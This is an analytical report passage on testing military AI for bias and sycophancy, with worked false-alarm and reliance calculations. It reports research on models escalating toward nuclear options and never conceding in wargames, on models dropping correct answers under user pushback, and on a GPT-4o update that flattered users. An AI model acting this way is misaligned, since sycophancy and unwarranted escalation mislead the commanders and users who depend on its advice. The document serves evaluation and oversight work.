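| Villages not attacked | 400 | 480 |
| Share of those with a false alarm | 5% | 0.8% |

The model passes a test for statistical bias, because the number of warnings equals the number of attacks in each region. Its precision and recall are also 80% in both regions. But a peaceful northern village is six times as likely as a peaceful southern one to get a false alarm. If troops search houses after every warning, the northern group will reasonably feel that the army is singling it out.

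This gap doesn't come from careless engineering. If *p* is the share of villages that attackers hit, then:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

When precision and recall are the same in both regions, the region with more attacks must have the higher false alarm rate, unless the model makes no false alarms. Engineers could equalize the false alarm rates by requiring stronger evidence for a warning in the north, but the model would then miss more attacks there. They could also let the model warn on weaker evidence in the south, but this would subject more southern families to pointless searches.

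So "unfairness between groups" also needs a more exact reference. The same model would pass a test for equal precision and fail a test for equal false alarm rates, and a team could cite the "equitable" principle for either test. The choice depends on what troops do after a warning, because a false alarm matters much less if they only fly a drone over the village.

### A lean toward escalation

An army would want to know whether a model that helps plan operations tends to recommend force. This tendency fits none of the four meanings of bias well. There is no true value for how forceful advice should be, and the tendency need not single out a group or favor a political party. It may come from human bias in the training data, but a commander needs to know how the finished model behaves.

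Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, measured this tendency in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. In those 76, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time, which produced about 380,000 responses across the whole benchmark.

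The share of escalation responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Google's Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%, but also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9%. A single average score for forcefulness could therefore make Gemini look cautious and hide its choices of nuclear use, which would worry a commander most.

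How much the models differed also depended on the subject. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. A headquarters that switches models may therefore get different advice in a crisis even if a test on a related subject found no difference between the two models.

Whether 23% counts as bias depends on what it is compared with. One option is human judgment. Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame between the US and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The commander's written guidance is probably a better standard than experts, because experts disagree and some have started wars, while testers can check whether a model's advice stays within the guidance.

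Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a reference answer, and the benchmark in effect used it in three ways:

- **The state.** Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers caution that such differences may be strategically appropriate. A planner who wants a realistic opponent for an exercise may even want them.
- **The framing.** Some versions added that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate of nuclear options for three models. A threat to survival is a fair reason to change an answer, while a reminder that nuclear weapons exist is not. The two always appeared together, so the results can't show which one mattered.
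- **Repetition.** All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. On the other third, a staff officer who asked once could easily have received different advice on a second try.

The last result is closer to what the operational test manual calls instability than to bias. The overall rates still describe a tendency, because each is based on thousands of responses.

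The benchmark tests single decisions with fixed choices, so it can't show what happens as a crisis continues. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used a simulation in which models led opposing states through a nuclear crisis, choosing actions from a numbered scale. Negative values represented concessions, and no model chose one in 21 matches. Jensen and colleagues summarize the study as showing that the models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never conceded.

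The simulation paper suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than capitulation, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. An experiment that let states make concessions in secret could help distinguish between these explanations. If models then conceded, reputation would be the more likely cause.

The simulation also shows why testers should record a model's choices as well as the outcomes. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, after a random "accident" built into the game raised its choices to 1,000, the top of the escalation ladder. The model had chosen 950 and 725, which are still extreme, but a tester who counted only the wars would wrongly conclude that it had chosen all-out war both times.

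Training seems to affect this tendency. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes an earlier wargame in which five models played countries over a simulated 14-day crisis. GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training on human ratings of its answers, escalated more than the others. This is weak evidence, since only one model lacked that training.

The Defense Innovation Board did consider escalation in 2019, under the principle of responsibility rather than bias. It worried that AI systems might interact with an enemy's systems too fast for leaders to find an "off-ramp", a diplomatic way to ease a crisis. Its suggestions included limits on the force a system may use and several layers of authorization. Those controls suit machines that act, but they would not catch a chatbot that gives a general four options, all of them forceful. A tester could detect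 this pattern by counting how often the model's lists of options include an off-ramp.

### A lean toward one side's sources

A model may also give some sources too much weight. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation built on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favored Western nations and disfavored Russia. That finding concerns countries rather than sources, but a similar lean could affect intelligence summaries. For example, a model might repeat an ally's report as fact but describe a local radio station's report as a claim.

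Testers should measure bias against each source's record rather than against equal trust, because some sources deserve more trust than others. In another invented example, an ally and a radio station disagree 300 times about whether a road is open, and the ally is right in 180 cases, or 60%. If the model's summaries give the ally's version an average confidence of 90%, the model overrates the ally by 30 percentage points. Testers should also swap the source labels on the reports without changing the text. If the model is more confident in whichever report has the ally's name, the name is affecting its confidence.

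The usual tests could miss this. If the ally wrongly calls as many roads open as it wrongly calls closed, the average error is zero. Tests of fairness between ethnic or religious groups, or of slant between political parties, wouldn't vary the source.

### Whether the ambiguity helps

The best argument for leaving "bias" undefined is that different programs need different tests. A tool that forecasts fuel demand should have low statistical error, and one that summarizes personnel files should treat men and women alike. A narrow definition would also exclude problems that nobody has thought of yet. The Pentagon's bias bounty, for example, covered only bias against legally protected groups, so a tendency to favor escalation would not have qualified. The 2020 promise to minimize "unintended bias" is broad enough to include that tendency, even though the Pentagon adopted it before chatbots were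 widely used.

The objection is that a team can choose the easiest meaning of bias after seeing the results. The team behind the village model could report that the model gave as many warnings as there were attacks, call it unbiased, and leave out the false alarms. A commander who reads "tested for bias" would have no way to know about those false alarms.

The meanings can also conflict. If engineers adjusted the village model to give both ethnic groups equal false alarm rates, one official might praise the change as equitable and another might object to it as ideological tuning. The Pentagon's rules don't settle which official would be right, and a cautious contractor might respond by not measuring the difference in false alarm rates.

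The ambiguity probably does more harm than good, and the Pentagon could remove it while keeping most of the flexibility. Each program would still choose its own meaning of bias, but would have to write the measure, the reference and the limit into its test plan before testing begins. For example, if the plan for the village model limited the false alarm rate in one region to twice the rate in the other, the model would fail and the commander would know why.

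## Sycophancy, and why guidance tests the user instead of the model

The public guidance covered so far mentions bias, though with varying meanings, but doesn't name sycophancy. Officials have approached the problem by focusing on users, through trust, usability and training. That helps with users who are too quick to believe a model, but much less when the model repeats their existing views.

### What a test of human-machine teaming measures

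In a test of human-machine teaming, people do realistic tasks with and without the AI, and testers compare the results. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists success rates, time taken and mental workload among the things to record. Surveys can also measure usability and trust, which the operational test manual covers too. O'Brien is a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center who now works for a contractor.

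If testers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, they can measure over-reliance and its opposite:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given

under-reliance = right answers rejected / right answers given

Suppose a chatbot gives mechanics 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. The mechanics accept 8 of the 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 40%, and reject 12 of the 80 right ones, so under-reliance is 15%. Testers need both figures, because mechanics who rejected every answer would score zero for over-reliance.

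Training can help. Defense One reported on a paper that compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public. The paper found that cadets can learn to be more appropriately skeptical of AI's answers while staying optimistic about its potential.

By contrast, the free training that the Department of Defense offered employees when it launched GenAI.mil was designed to "build confidence in using AI". The platform also reminds users to double-check everything, according to a Department of Defense page from a base in Texas. This is good advice, but few people will check every answer, and the reminder doesn't help them decide which ones to check.

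British advisers have concentrated on whether users can object to a system's output. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a talk by Alex Blanchard of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, on AI that supports targeting decisions. He argued that false information causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard it. Panel members also wanted ways for people to disagree with the machine. These safeguards would help if a system labelled a civilian as a fighter and the operator doubted the label. But if the operator already suspects the civilian and the system's output supports that suspicion, the operator has no reason to object.

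### Why a trained user can still be misled

In an invented example, a mechanic has to choose between two possible causes of a fault and is right 70% of the time. A model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the mechanic's. The mechanic checks the manual whenever the two disagree, as a good course would teach. They agree on the right cause in 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9) and on the wrong one in 3% (0.3 × 0.1), so:

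P(right, given agreement) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) ≈ 95%

Agreement is strong evidence here, so the mechanic can reasonably rely on it. If the model instead repeats whatever the mechanic believes, the two always agree, but the mechanic is still right only 70% of the time. Even if the model echoes the mechanic in only one case in five and answers independently in the rest, the share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong rises from 4.5% to 11.5%.

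Experiments provide similar evidence. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes a Princeton paper, which found that a popular chatbot's default behavior affected people much as confirmatory evidence does, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". The article also cites Wharton researchers who found that people rely on a model's judgment even when they know it is wrong.

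A course on spotting flattery would address only part of the problem. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study that separates a sycophantic demeanor from opinion adaptation, in which the model shifts its view toward the user's. A model can adapt its opinion in a dry, professional tone that gives the user no warning.

Training in how to ask questions is more promising because it changes what the model receives. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, ran controlled experiments on how the wording of a prompt affects sycophancy, and they advise asking the model rather than telling it. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, a paper on sycophantic military AI, recommends user training alongside technical fixes because he doubts that design alone can remove the tendency. The Asser Institute's summary of his paper, also titled *Digital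 yes-men* (2025), suggests teaching officers to avoid language that triggers conformity. But a neutral question won't help much if the planning file the officer uploads begins with the commander's opinion.

### How testers measure sycophancy in the model

As in the maintenance example, testers can compare a model's neutral answers with its answers to a user who states a belief. They can also push back after the model has answered. These methods test slightly different things, because only the second shows whether the model changes an answer it has already given. Mechanics will both state beliefs in their questions and push back on answers, so a thorough test needs both methods.

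In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed more of their answers when the user pushed back harder. They changed 4% to 11% when the user only asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user made a false counter-claim. The rate of sycophantic changes, in which a correct answer became incorrect, ranged from 13% to 27.5% across the models. It was 18% for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step, so reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

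A test with a single round of pushback may understate the risk in a long planning session. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites studies, one with up to 25 turns, in which repeated pushback overturned more answers. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic behavior persisted in 78.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 77.2% to 79.8%). The width of that interval suggests roughly 4,000 cases.

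Fanous and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. The UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An army therefore needs a current figure for the model it plans to use. The institute also found that the choice of grader affected the score much more than the topic did. If a program changes graders between two versions of a chatbot, an apparent improvement may come entirely from the new grader.

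Testers who vary the user's rank could also track the model's confidence. *PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, measures confidence in both the right answer and an authority's false claim, across 21 models and 13 subjects. This could reveal a model that still gives the right answer after a colonel's false claim but is much less sure of it, and might give way if the colonel insisted.

Pushback can also fix wrong answers, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls "progressive" sycophancy, as opposed to the "regressive" kind. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of correct answers it abandons for incorrect ones, and *r* the share of incorrect answers it corrects, then pushback changes its accuracy by:

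(1 − a) × r − a × c

If a model is right half the time, pushback raises its accuracy whenever *r* is higher than *c*. A model that is right 90% of the time has so few mistakes to fix that pushback would lower its accuracy once *c* passed 11%, even if the model corrected all of them. Challenging the chatbot could therefore help a unit with a weak model and hurt one with a strong model.

Test design affects the rates of both sycophancy and self-correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models lacked room to finish reasoning, both behaviors seemed to come from a single tendency to change the answer. With more room, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect. A tester who allows only one-letter replies to make scoring easier may therefore get a worse result than troops would see in normal use.

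These rates also cover only one kind of sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that people also use the word for excessive praise and for withholding corrective feedback. A model could stick to every correct fact but still call a captain's flawed plan excellent. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses separate benchmarks for factual answers, agreement with opinions, and protecting the user's self-image.

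### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Relying on users' approval can make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks the company ran before release.

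| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including those for behavior |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly check for it. The company weighed a few experts' doubts about the update against good scores and happy users, and decided to release it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

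In OpenAI's early assessment, the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. If that is right, users' approval contributed to the problem and then made it harder to notice. This is the company's own account, but it is more believable because it reflects badly on the company.

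Real use exposed the behavior quickly. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, far more than take part in any operational test. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block releases over behavioral problems even when user trials look good.

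### Defense writers who name sycophancy

O'Brien, writing in a journal for test professionals, makes the defense field's clearest request for such a test. She suggests that evaluators include a statistically useful sample of four kinds of prompts. The examples here apply them to the vehicle-maintenance model.

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| The correct answer is "no" | Can this truck tow ten tons? (It can't.) |
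| The user makes a false assumption | The fuel pump has failed, so which part do I order? (The pump works.) |
| The question contains a negation | Which warning lights, other than the oil light, mean I should stop? |
| The documents don't contain the answer | What is the torque setting for a truck that no manual covers? |

O'Brien also suggests follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" to see whether a good answer turns into a bad one. A small team could carry out this plan, but testers should also mix in questions whose correct answer is "yes", because a model that answered "no" to everything would do well on the first kind of prompt. She sets no pass mark, and her article is professional advice rather than official guidance.

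She attributes sycophancy to training on human ratings, but the evidence is mixed. One study reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that large models already agreed with users before such training, and that the training neither added to the tendency nor removed it. A more recent test of OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy before the later stages of training and clear agreement with users afterward. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) reports that the Army is working on VictorBot, and that some experts worry about sycophancy in combat. Given the mixed evidence, the Army can't assume that a different training method would prevent it.

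China's military press has also warned about sycophancy, though without obliging anyone to test a model for it. In June 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that an article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" and far more dangerous in war than in daily life.

### When real users would expose the problem

Operational tests could still catch sycophancy without naming it if mistaken users followed the model's advice and the mission suffered. User tests can also show how people perceive sycophancy, which automated tests can't. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current research for not evaluating this perception.

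Vehicle repair suits this approach because the repair eventually shows whether a diagnosis was right. Testers could plant a fault whose symptoms suggest the wrong cause and have each mechanic write down a diagnosis before consulting the model. They could then tell half the mechanics to state their diagnosis to the model and the other half to ask it an open question. If mechanics in the first group keep more of their wrong diagnoses, the model's answers are probably sycophantic.

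Without planted faults, whether a test reveals sycophancy depends on chance. Suppose crews are wrong in one consultation in ten, and the model agrees with a fifth of those errors. Only 2% of consultations would show sycophancy, and a trial with 50 consultations would have a 36% chance of showing none (0.98⁵⁰). Even if one case appeared, testers might blame the mechanic rather than the model.

User tests fail more completely when nobody involved knows the right answer. An intelligence officer may believe that a militia is about to leave a town, and the model may agree. If the exercise ends before the militia would have moved, and its designers never decided what the militia would do, evaluators cannot tell whether the officer and the model were right. The officer still finishes sooner, reports a lower workload and rates the tool as highly trustworthy. A sycophantic model could therefore score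 better on these measures than one that raised an objection. The error can also affect later decisions. Members of the UK Ministry of Defence panel warned that AI used in the steps before targeting can have an "invisible" but significant influence on later choices.

Testers can still learn something in these cases by asking a question twice, with the user stating opposite beliefs, as in the river-crossing example. Suppose the model agrees with one analyst that a convoy will take the northern road and with another that it will take the southern one. If the convoy must take exactly one of the roads, one of the model's answers is wrong. If that happened on 50 of 200 such questions, testers would know that at least 50 of the 400 answers were wrong, even without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.
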